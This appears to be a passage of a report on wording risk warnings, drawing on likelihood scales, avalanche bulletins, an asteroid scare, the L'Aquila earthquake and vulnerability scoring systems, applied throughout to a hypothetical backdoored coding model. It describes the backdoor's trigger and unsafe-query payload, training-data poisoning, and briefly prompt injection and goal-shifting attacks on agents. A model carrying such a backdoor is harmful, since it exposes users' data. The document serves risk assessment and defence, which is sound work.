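Ebert and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer to receive numbers but are more hesitant to give them. A common compromise is to keep the words and define them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does this in its reports. So do American intelligence analysts, who follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, a 2015 standard for analytic writing. These are the main terms in each.

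| IPCC term | Chance | Directive 203 term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

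The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", while the directive's ranges meet only at their edges. The differences matter most for rare events. In the earlier invented example, the coding model had a 2% chance of harming at least one user in a month. That chance is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, "almost no chance" on the directive's, and "unlikely" on the scale that Thumlert and colleagues propose for avalanches. The 0.02% chance for the single customer is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and below the lowest range on the directive's. If a notice used one of these words without defining it, readers could take it in any of these senses.

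Both standards separate likelihood from confidence. The IPCC rates confidence in five steps from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount, quality, and agreement of the evidence. Low confidence means the evidence is thin or conflicting, but the event could still be probable. Unless stated otherwise, an IPCC finding with a likelihood term also has high or very high confidence.

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because the combination can confuse readers. A hurried reader could take "We have low confidence that this model is unlikely to contain a backdoor" to mean that a backdoor is likely, that it is unlikely, or that nobody knows. Two sentences would be clearer: "We think a backdoor is unlikely. We have little evidence either way."

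The mountaineering magazine bergundsteigen notes that avalanche forecasts have no consistent way of expressing uncertainty. Avalanche Canada puts a general statement of confidence at the very end of its forecasts, where it gives readers little practical advice. American centres have no fixed place for such a statement. One American forecast described the new snow as possibly sensitive but possibly also stable, which the magazine regards as a wordy way of saying "I don't know."

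Defining likelihood words helps only if readers take in the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. The estimates were consistently too close to 50%, so volunteers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions did not fix this. Readers agreed more with one another and with the IPCC when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the sentence. A 2014 study in 24 countries found the same pattern in 17 languages.

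In the 2009 experiment, people's views on climate change also affected how they read the words, while the numbers helped whatever their views. People have strong opinions about AI too, so a word such as "unlikely" might reassure an enthusiast but not a sceptic. A number beside the word would give both readers the same figure to start from.

A range can still be too wide to be useful. "Very unlikely (less than 10%)" covers both a 9% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, which a buyer might treat very differently. A notice about a rare failure needs a narrower range, or a statement that nobody can give one.

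### Whether readers can use the detailed layers

Avalanche bulletins assume that people who need more than the danger level will read further and apply the details to their own plans. Haegeli, Mitterer and colleagues tested this in 2022 in *Insights on How Avalanche Forecast Users Combine Danger Ratings with Steepness*, with 2,145 people from the user panels of the Swiss service and the joint service for Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino. Each participant read two forecasts and, for each, ranked four slopes on a map by avalanche risk. To rank them correctly, participants had to identify which slopes were in the more dangerous area and then take steepness into account.

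About 27% of the rankings contained errors or left out some of the information. The share was only 7% or 8% when the avalanche danger applied to slopes facing every direction. Among the four forecasts that limited the danger to certain directions, it was 8% for one and between 46% and 57% for the other three. Many people ignored the direction a slope faced, and others overlooked its elevation. These were experienced users, 89% of whom had taken a formal avalanche course.

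In more than half of the rankings, participants used all the information but gave the danger rating too much weight. They sorted the slopes first by danger rating and then by steepness, so they ranked a gentle slope in the dangerous area above a very steep one outside it, although slopes gentler than 30 degrees generally don't produce avalanches. A buyer could make the same mistake with AI models. A model with a "high" rating that only drafts newsletters may pose less risk to a clinic than one with a "moderate" rating that can change patient records.

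Participants also misunderstood technical terms. European services define "extremely steep" as 40 degrees or more, but about half of the participants thought it began at a steeper angle, so they could underestimate how much terrain a forecast covered. Ordinary words with special definitions may be riskier than unfamiliar jargon, because readers don't realise they need to look them up.

Simpler wording seems to help people with little training. In *Travel and terrain advice statements in public avalanche bulletins*, Fisher, Haegeli and Mair showed survey participants different versions of the same advice. People with no training or only an introductory course found it easier to understand with less jargon and more useful with an added explanation. But participants rated their own understanding, and the researchers didn't test whether they could act on the advice. Such ratings can be misleading,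 since Haegeli and colleagues found 449 people who were potentially overconfident about the steepness terms. Fisher and colleagues also cite a survey by Finn (2020), in which roughly half of the participants had trouble applying a bulletin's details to particular slopes.

Colorado's avalanche centre surveyed people in 2026 after a dangerous three weeks in February and received 357 responses, according to The Colorado Sun. Of those who had gone into the backcountry, 92% said the avalanche conditions had influenced their plans, and 70% said they had avoided slopes facing the directions named in the warnings, so many reported using more than the headline rating. But the survey didn't test whether they had understood the forecasts. It relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, and many of them had already signed up to take part in the centre's research.

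European avalanche services are now revising their danger scale. Avalanche.report's *Join in* (2026) asks readers to help make the scale's descriptions easier to understand, because they have barely changed in 30 years.

### Wording a warning about a rare, severe failure

Ebert and colleagues identify a dilemma in warning people about any rare, severe event. Suppose the chance of triggering an avalanche on a slope under "high" danger is between 10% and 20%. Calling this "likely" would be false, but calling it "unlikely", which is accurate, could encourage someone to take a deadly risk. Giving only the number might not help either, because people may dismiss a small probability.

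One of their solutions is to describe how easily something can go wrong. Avalanches might be "very easy to trigger" even though most people who cross a slope won't trigger one. For an AI model with a known trigger, a notice can give a number: "When a request names this payment library, about half of the answers contain an unsafe database query." This proportion is *a* in the likelihood formula. It can be large even when harm is rare overall, so a warning can be both accurate and alarming. Writers can't use this wording if nobody knows the trigger.

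Ebert and colleagues' other solution is to report relative risk, for example by saying that triggering an avalanche is up to ten times as likely today as yesterday. Avalanche forecasters can compare today with yesterday or with a "low" day, but AI raters have no agreed "low" model to compare with. A relative figure can also exaggerate a small change, as CrowdStrike's "almost 50%" for DeepSeek-R1 did, so a notice that uses one should also give both absolute rates. Ebert and colleagues did not test either solution on readers.

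A notice also has to make clear what its probability refers to. If the coding model has "a 2% chance of causing harm this month", its chance of causing harm within a year is also close to 2%, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about whether the model has the failure mode at all. A reader might expect the yearly chance to be about 20%. A better wording would be "Of 100 models with this history, we would expect about two to contain the flaw, and those two would almost certainly harm at least one user within a month." The single customer's 0.02% monthly risk, however, would grow to about 0.2% after a year at the same rate of use.

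If the notice includes a danger level, the ratio between levels should appear next to it, for example "each level is about ten times as serious as the one below". This is meant to stop readers from treating the scale as linear, as Morgan and Ebert found they did, although neither team tested whether such a sentence works. The Ipsos Reid result is a reason to doubt that an explanation alone would be enough.

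None of these studies tested warnings about AI. Readers of AI warnings would probably also disagree about what likelihood words mean, since researchers have found this disagreement among skiers, avalanche professionals and readers of climate reports in many countries. They may also assume that danger rises in equal steps from one level to the next, if evenly spaced numbers and colours cause that assumption. It is less certain that they would overestimate probabilities. Most skiers can picture an avalanche, but a clinic manager who has never heard of a backdoor in a language model could just as easily underestimate the chance.

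Skiers read avalanche bulletins repeatedly, and many have taken courses, but a manager choosing software might see a single hazard notice and have no training in reading it. The avalanche surveys could be adapted cheaply for these managers. A tester could show them a draft notice and ask how many of 100 models with that notice they would expect to contain the flaw, how much worse the next level would be, and which of two products they would keep away from patient records.

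## An asteroid and an earthquake: two warnings about improbable, large events

Warnings about asteroids and large earthquakes are much rarer than avalanche bulletins, and the events they warn of usually don't happen. In February 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, then cut the estimate almost to zero within a week. In March 2009, an Italian official told the public that the tremors around the city of L'Aquila posed no danger. Six days later, an earthquake there killed more than 300 people.

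### How astronomers grade an asteroid

Astronomers rate the danger from an asteroid from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale. Richard Binzel of MIT created the scale, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it in Torino, Italy, in 1999. As *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* explains, the level depends on the probability of a collision and on the object's kinetic energy, which determines how much damage it would do. Astronomers are supposed to give the date of the encounter with the level, so that people know how urgent the threat is.

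Kinetic energy is half an object's mass times the square of its speed. At the same speed and density, an asteroid 90 metres across has about 11 times the energy of one 40 metres across.

The Torino Scale divides a chart of probability and energy into zones instead of multiplying the two. If the chance of a collision is at least 1%, an asteroid that could destroy a locality gets level 3, and one that could devastate a region gets level 4. Level 10 means a certain collision that would cause a global climatic catastrophe. According to The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale*, level 0 covers both collisions that have practically no chance of happening and objects that would burn up in the atmosphere, so even a certain collision can be level 0.

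The original wording described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Binzel said in MIT's *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* that some critics thought the scale was frightening people, the opposite of its purpose. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, also worried about credibility. He complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

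After consulting astronomers for nearly a year, the working group rewrote the descriptions but left the calculations unchanged (MIT News, 2005). Levels 2 to 4 now merit "attention by astronomers". The new description of level 3, which WTTW News (2025) quotes, adds that new observations will most likely return the object to level 0. It recommends public attention only if the encounter is less than a decade away.

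### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy calculate impact probabilities independently, and all three soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The main steps are below, mostly in NASA's figures.

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Torino level |
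|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | 0, then 1 |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | 1 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The three centres had to coordinate the change from level 1 to level 3. In late January they estimated the chance of impact at 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). Small differences near the 1% threshold could have put the asteroid at different levels on different websites. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), the centres agreed to tolerate minor differences but to cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January.

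Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group that NASA coordinates, issued its first formal warning outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) resembles a layered hazard notice. It opens with the probability, the date, the regions where an impact could occur, the asteroid's size and the expected damage. An entry headed "When will there be new information?" lists the period through early April 2025 and the period from June 2028, when the asteroid would be visible again. Below this summary, IAWN explained that the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall below 1%.

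On the same day, ESA (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.2% and warned that such figures often rise before they drop to zero. ESA also advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss. IAWN (2025) then agreed to issue another notice if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view.

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the asteroid's 3.1% impact probability was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% on the same day. Apophis, an asteroid discovered in 2004, peaked at a slightly lower 2.7% but reached level 4 on the Torino scale because it is larger, at 335 metres across.

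Borzych judges the public communication a success overall, with some problems. NASA said little at first, to avoid dramatising a danger that would probably disappear. A few news outlets concluded that NASA wasn't involved. NASA also asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land. An amateur published one anyway, and it was fairly accurate at the time. A newspaper then redrew the path so that it crossed several other countries, and smaller papers copied the error.

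### Why the probability rose first

Early observations of an asteroid fit many slightly different orbits. Astronomers calculate where each orbit would put the asteroid on the day of the encounter, which gives a long, thin region of possible positions. The impact probability is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers, weighted by how well each orbit fits the observations.

Suppose the asteroid's possible positions are spread evenly along a line a million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,750 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of impact is about 1.3%. New observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, even though neither Earth's path nor the asteroid's has changed. If further observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. In reality, positions near the ends of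 the line are less likely than those in the middle, so the probability falls steeply instead of dropping straight to zero.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall in the estimated risk as a well-understood pattern. But the estimate would also have risen at first if the asteroid had been on course to hit Earth. A reader who learned to ignore rising estimates because they usually collapse would also ignore the warning of a real impact.

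If the estimates are sound, there is also a limit on how often they can rise steeply. About a tenth of the asteroids that ever reach a 10% chance of impact should hit. If more than 13% of those starting at 1.3% reached 10%, more than 1.3% would hit, contradicting the starting estimate. IAWN could therefore have told governments in January that the estimate had at most about a 13% chance of ever reaching IAWN's 10% threshold. This forecast would prepare readers for a rise without implying that a rise is a false alarm.

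### What measurement settled

The agencies knew when better evidence would arrive, so they could put off expensive decisions. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which recommends responses in space, decided in early February that it was too soon to plan a mission. It would reconsider when the asteroid faded in late April or May, and waiting until then would lose little time.

The schedule depended on which instruments were available and when. The one usable radar could have observed the asteroid only until about 29 December, before NASA had confirmed its level 1 rating. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, wrecked in 2020, could have observed it for longer. One radar astronomer told Borzych that Arecibo would probably have removed the asteroid from the risk list early on.

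Astronomers took longer to settle the asteroid's size than its threat to Earth. The first estimate, 40 to 90 metres, included sizes above and below the 50-metre threshold that NASA used for level 3. In March 2025, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the estimate to 60 metres, give or take 7.

After the asteroid returned to level 0, it could still have hit the Moon. The chance of that rose to 4.3% by June 2025, and an impact could have affected satellites around Earth. The rating did not reflect this risk because the Torino scale covers only collisions with Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that new Webb observations in February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, it should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, with an uncertainty of 800 kilometres.

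### The reassurance before L'Aquila

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months. A local technician claimed that he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a gas that seeps from the ground, and many residents were frightened. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department convened its expert advisers in the city.

Before the meeting, the department's deputy head told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. At the meeting, the experts considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule one out.

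The official was wrong that the small earthquakes reduced the danger. A series of small earthquakes usually ends without a large one, but a large one is more likely during the series than in a quiet week. Small earthquakes also release far too little energy to make a fault safe. It would take about a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.

Two more tremors shook the city, one late on 5 April and the other shortly after midnight. Many families traditionally went outdoors after such shocks, but relatives later testified that some victims had stayed inside because of the official reassurance. The main earthquake, of magnitude 6.3, struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April.

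In October 2012, a court convicted the deputy head and six of the experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and falsely reassuring the public, but critics around the world complained that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut the deputy head's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

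It would have been accurate to say "A large earthquake is unlikely this week", but residents also needed to know that the chance had gone up and that nobody could rule one out. Sleeping outdoors was an easy precaution they already knew, and being told there was "no danger" took away their reason to do it.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it finds poisoned files in its training data, removes them and announces that its next model is safer. Removing the files does reduce the danger from them. But finding them is also evidence that somebody has been trying to poison the data, and there may be more poisoned files that the developer hasn't recognised. Like the tremors, the discovery could be a reason to raise the estimate of the danger.

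### Stating a small probability that has grown

After the earthquake, the Italian government appointed seismologists to an International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. According to the executive summary of its *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), the commission was to report what scientists knew about short-term prediction and suggest how authorities should use possible warning signs.

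Jordan, the commission's chair, writes in *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2010) that nobody has a reliable method for predicting that a particular earthquake will happen, which is called deterministic prediction. Probabilistic forecasts are possible, however, because earthquakes tend to cluster in time and space. Recent activity can sometimes raise the short-term probability of an earthquake to between 100 and 1,000 times its long-term value.

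Even so, the new probability is often small. Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes near a town once in 300 years on average. The chance on an ordinary day is then about 1 in 110,000. A hundredfold rise makes it about 1 in 1,100, or 0.09%. If it stayed there for a week, the weekly chance would be about 0.6%. An authority that evacuated the town every time the weekly chance reached 0.6% would evacuate it about 160 times for each damaging earthquake.

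A forecast that reports a relative figure, such as the hundredfold rise, should also give both probabilities for the same place, magnitude and period: "The chance of a damaging earthquake near the town today is about 1 in 1,100. On an ordinary day it is about 1 in 110,000." Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014), in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*, also want forecasts to include the probability of strong shaking. This is more useful to a household than the chance that a fault will break, because shaking damages the house.

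The commission's full report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), recommends standard alert procedures, with probability thresholds based on an objective analysis of costs and benefits. It also counts less tangible benefits, such as psychological preparedness, and recommends that authorities follow social scientists' findings on public communication.

In the simplest cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of the event. At 1 in 1,100, a precaution for the day must cost less than 1/1,100 of that loss. Checking an emergency kit easily passes this test, but evacuating a city may not. An authority can therefore advise people to check their kits without advising them to evacuate or claiming that an earthquake is likely.

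The same reasoning applies to the clinic in the coding example. A small rise in the chance of a backdoor could justify having a colleague check every database query for a month, but the chance would have to rise much further to justify replacing the model.

### Which is closer to a hidden AI failure

A hidden backdoor is more like the earthquake than the asteroid in how much anyone can learn before the event. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path, and they knew when they could next measure it. Seismologists rely mostly on how often large earthquakes followed similar activity in the past. When the tremors stop, the forecast returns to its usual level, but nobody learns whether the fault came close to breaking. Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger may likewise never find out whether they were right.

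Whether the model has the backdoor, though, is more like the question about the asteroid. The answer is already fixed, just as 2024 YR4 was already on a path that would hit or miss. The probability *h* reflects the rater's uncertainty, so the right evidence could quickly move it towards zero or one, and it could rise before falling sharply.

Suppose investigators know that one of 100 models was trained on poisoned files, but not which one. Each model has a 1% chance of being the poisoned one. If purchasing records then rule out 80 models, the chance for each of the other 20 rises to 5%, although none of those models has changed. If a training log later rules out one of the 20, that model's chance falls to zero. A buyer who had been told to expect this pattern would be less likely to take the rise as proof of a backdoor, or the later fall as proof that the original warning was a mistake.

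But this works only if somebody has kept the records. Astronomers lost their chance to use radar because the asteroid moved away, though it will come back into view in 2028. If a developer deletes its training data or logs, investigators could lose that evidence permanently.

Both comparisons also make the likelihood of a hidden AI failure look easier to estimate than it is. Farnocchia puts the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years, so the background chance of one between early 2025 and the end of 2032 is about 0.16%. The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at about 20 times that. Seismologists also have a background rate, from instruments and historical records. AI raters have no such rate for learned backdoors, so they can't say how many times higher than normal a suspect model's danger is.

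An attacker might respond to a warning about a backdoor by using it at once, whereas a warning has no effect on an asteroid or a fault. A backdoor warning also can't include a date, as an asteroid warning does, because an unknown trigger could arrive on any day.

A company can withdraw an online model within hours, whereas nobody can prevent an earthquake and deflecting an asteroid takes years of preparation. The company can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence if the withdrawal is brief and customers have something else to use.

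IAWN's entry on new information would be worth copying into an AI notice. If the developer has commissioned an audit of its training data, the entry can give the date the results are due. If nobody has planned further investigation, it should state that, so readers don't expect the uncertainty to clear up by itself.

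## Software vulnerability scores applied to AI models

Security teams have far more past data for rating flaws in ordinary software than anyone has on backdoors in AI models. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists more than 318,000 flaws, each with its own CVE number. Teams can't fix them all at once, so they use scores to decide which to fix first. Microsoft and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, have adapted such ratings for AI.

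### Severity, likelihood and known attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the American non-profit FIRST, grades the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Under version 4.0, a scorer fills in eleven fields to get a base score. Five describe the attack: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, which conditions and privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the flawed system and then in other systems. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that each damage field can be high, low or none. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

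FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk. A flaw gets the same base score on a hospital's main server as on a spare laptop with nothing on it. Scorers can refine the score with threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers are using the flaw, and environmental metrics, which reflect how a particular organisation uses the software. If they leave these blank, the calculation uses worst-case values, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, leaves both refinements to its users.

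The base score combines how much harm an attack would do with how easy the attack would be. An easy attack may still be unlikely, because attackers ignore most flaws.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) separately estimates the likelihood that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. The estimate covers exploitation anywhere, so a company can't read it as its own chance of being attacked. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version used 16 variables and fit in a spreadsheet, while the second used a machine-learning model with more than 1,000 variables.

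The fifth version of EPSS was due on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with the fourth on how well each ranks exploited flaws above the rest. The fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633, where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security trains the model and sells support for it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but anyone can check EPSS against later attacks.

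EPSS scores can also jump when the scoring model is updated. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day a new version of EPSS was due. The new version is a more plausible cause than a sudden change in attackers' behaviour. Anyone publishing a notice about an AI model should tell readers when a rating has changed only because the rating method has.

Security teams also keep lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* recommends using such lists together with CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw is, and EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it.

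The likelihood that a flaw will be exploited is easily confused with its severity. Xavier Mertens, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, published a script that labels a flaw "critical" if its EPSS score, which estimates likelihood, is at least 90% and "low" if it is under 10%. CVSS uses the same words for severity, so a reader who sees only the label could mistake a minor flaw that is likely to be exploited for a severe one. The script would also have labeled CVE-2026-5613 "low" both before and after its score rose nearly eightfold.

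### Microsoft's and OWASP's schemes for AI

Microsoft announced a severity classification for AI flaws in August 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The version in use in June 2026 covers attacks that manipulate a model's answers and attacks that extract information from it. Microsoft rates prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that a model reads, as "critical" if it lets the attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating is "important", one level lower. Ratings for attacks that extract information depend mainly on how confidential the information is.

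The classification has no entry for poisoned training data or backdoors. Its category for manipulated answers covers only attacks that leave the model unchanged, and planting a backdoor changes the model. Microsoft also decides whether harmful content is within the scope of an investigation, but doesn't give it a severity rating. It reserves the right to classify flaws that the document doesn't cover, so it could still rate backdoors case by case. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that it was not changing its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs fixing.

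OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is for AI agents. According to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), OWASP expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026. Huang announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The security company Spektion (2026) still listed version 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

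AIVSS starts from the CVSS base score, *B*, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *E*

final score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*.

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps memories between sessions. *E* is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if nobody has reported a way. *M* is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

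Under this formula, a minor flaw can get a high score in a powerful agent. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate results. The base score is 2.1, and the uplift raises it to 7.1. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy. This advice also suits a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

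### Scoring the clinic's coding model

Suppose a researcher suspects that the clinic's coding model contains the backdoor from the opening example, in which naming a payment library makes the model write an unsafe database query. The clinic runs the model as an agent that edits files in a test environment, and a person approves each release. The table shows three ways to fill in the CVSS fields, with scores taken from OWASP's worked examples that use the same combinations.

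| CVSS field | Mild reading | Middle reading | Severe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's location | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Attack complexity | High | High | Low |
| Special conditions | None | None | None |
| Privileges needed | None | None | None |
| User interaction | Active | Active | None |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High | High |
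| Loss of integrity | Low | High | High |
| Loss of availability | None | None | High |
| Damage to other systems (three fields) | None | None | None |
| **Base score** | **2.1 (low)** | **7.4 (high)** | **9.3 (critical)** |

The attacker's location and privileges are easy to fill in, because anyone on the internet can open the booking page. Complexity and user interaction depend on when the attack starts. If it starts when the programmer names the library, the attacker needs a user to ask for the page and publish it, and can't easily make that happen. If it starts once the page is online, the attacker needs no help and the attack is simple. The damage fields depend on what the database holds and on whether the query lets outsiders change or delete records as well as read them. If nobody had identified the payload, the values in all the damage fields would be guesses.

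FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity. A scorer who followed this strictly would choose 9.3, or higher if the damage could spread to other systems. But this would make nearly every backdoor with an unknown payload critical, so the score would no longer help anyone choose between models.

None of the fields covers *h*, the chance that the model has the backdoor. CVSS assumes the flaw exists, so the score would be 9.3 whether *h* was 2% or 100%. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary flaw, because somebody has usually demonstrated it before anyone scores it.

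Suppose a scorer applying AIVSS gives the agent 1 each for acting on ordinary language and generating code, 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 each for changing identity and working with other agents. The factors add up to 5. With no protections, the three readings give these results.

| Reading | CVSS base score | AIVSS if nobody has reported an exploit | AIVSS if someone has demonstrated one |
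|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.1 | 4.1 (medium) | 5.9 (medium) |
| Middle | 7.4 | 8.1 (high) | 8.7 (high) |
| Severe | 9.3 | 9.5 (critical) | 9.6 (critical) |

On the severe reading, evidence that attackers were already using the backdoor would raise the score only to 9.7. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so they would give a theoretical backdoor the same priority as one being exploited.

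Protections have a much larger effect. Strong protections would cut the 9.6 to 6.5, a medium score well below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the baseline "floor". OWASP says the multiplier for strong protections is provisional and that it will adjust the value as organisations report results. A scorer would also have trouble showing that a protection against a hidden trigger was strong, because OWASP requires evidence that the protection works under real conditions.

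OWASP's own results also cluster at the top of the scale. Its ten examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but seven are finally rated critical and the other three high. OWASP warns users not to average the scores, because a step from 5 to 6 doesn't mean the same as one from 9 to 10. Yet its formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores as if the steps were equal.

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS and three other older schemes to 56 attacks on language models, including eight that used poisoning or backdoors. They also found that the scores varied little, and they conclude that many of the schemes' fields don't suit such attacks.

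That evidence is fairly weak, because three language models did the scoring and the researchers then reviewed the reasoning. In a check on nine known software flaws, the models' CVSS entries matched the official ones for seven, but the models may have seen the official entries in training. Similar scores could also mean that the attacks really were similarly severe. The clinic's model presents a different problem, because a single backdoor in it can get almost any score.

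### What changes when a model has learned the flaw

When researchers report an ordinary flaw, they can usually point to the faulty code. If the clinic's booking page has an unsafe query, a programmer can rewrite that line and check that the attack no longer works. But the model wrote that query because of many weights acting together, so nobody can point to a line in the model that caused it.

A public warning about a software flaw usually names a version that fixes it. But a retrained version of an AI model may not fix a backdoor, because triggers can survive further training.

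Software flaws spread when companies build a faulty library into their own products. Companies can often find the library by searching for its name or for a digital fingerprint of its files. Further training changes a model's weights, so its files no longer match the original's. Companies would need records of which model their product came from to find out whether a warning about that model applied to them.

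Learned backdoors have no record of attacks, which is the most important difference for a rating. EPSS can estimate the chance that a software flaw will be exploited because its makers can compare thousands of flaws with what attackers later did. It also scores only published CVEs, which excludes a suspected backdoor without a CVE number. Assigning a number wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be few comparable cases to train EPSS on.

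Even a real attack might never enter such a record. If an outsider stole the clinic's data through the unsafe query, investigators would find a common mistake in the booking page and probably blame the programmer. They would have little reason to ask which model wrote the code, or whether the same request without the library's name would have produced a safe query. To build a useful record, investigators would need to save the prompts behind AI-written code and retest them after an incident.

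### When a risk matrix ranks hazards in the wrong order

A rater who has estimates of both likelihood and size may want to combine them in a risk matrix. This is a grid with likelihood on one side and size on the other, and each cell has a grade such as "low", "medium" or "high". The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised these grids in his 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples. One piece of equipment leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably fall in the highest frequency category of a matrix from an American military standard. But the matrix would class each one-ounce leak as negligible and grade the first hazard medium, while it would grade the second high. The equipment that loses over five times as much fuel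 therefore gets the lower grade.

The example assumes that only the total amount of fuel matters. If a sudden 10-pound spill could reach a stream and small drips could not, the matrix might be right. No one can tell whether it is right until its users say what harm they are measuring.

Cox also showed that errors can be systematic when severe hazards are rarer than mild ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits likelihood at 50% a year and losses at $500,000. A hazard is rated low if it falls below both thresholds and medium if it exceeds only one.

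| Hazard | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Matrix grade | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | $375,000 | Low | About $141,000 |
| B | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |

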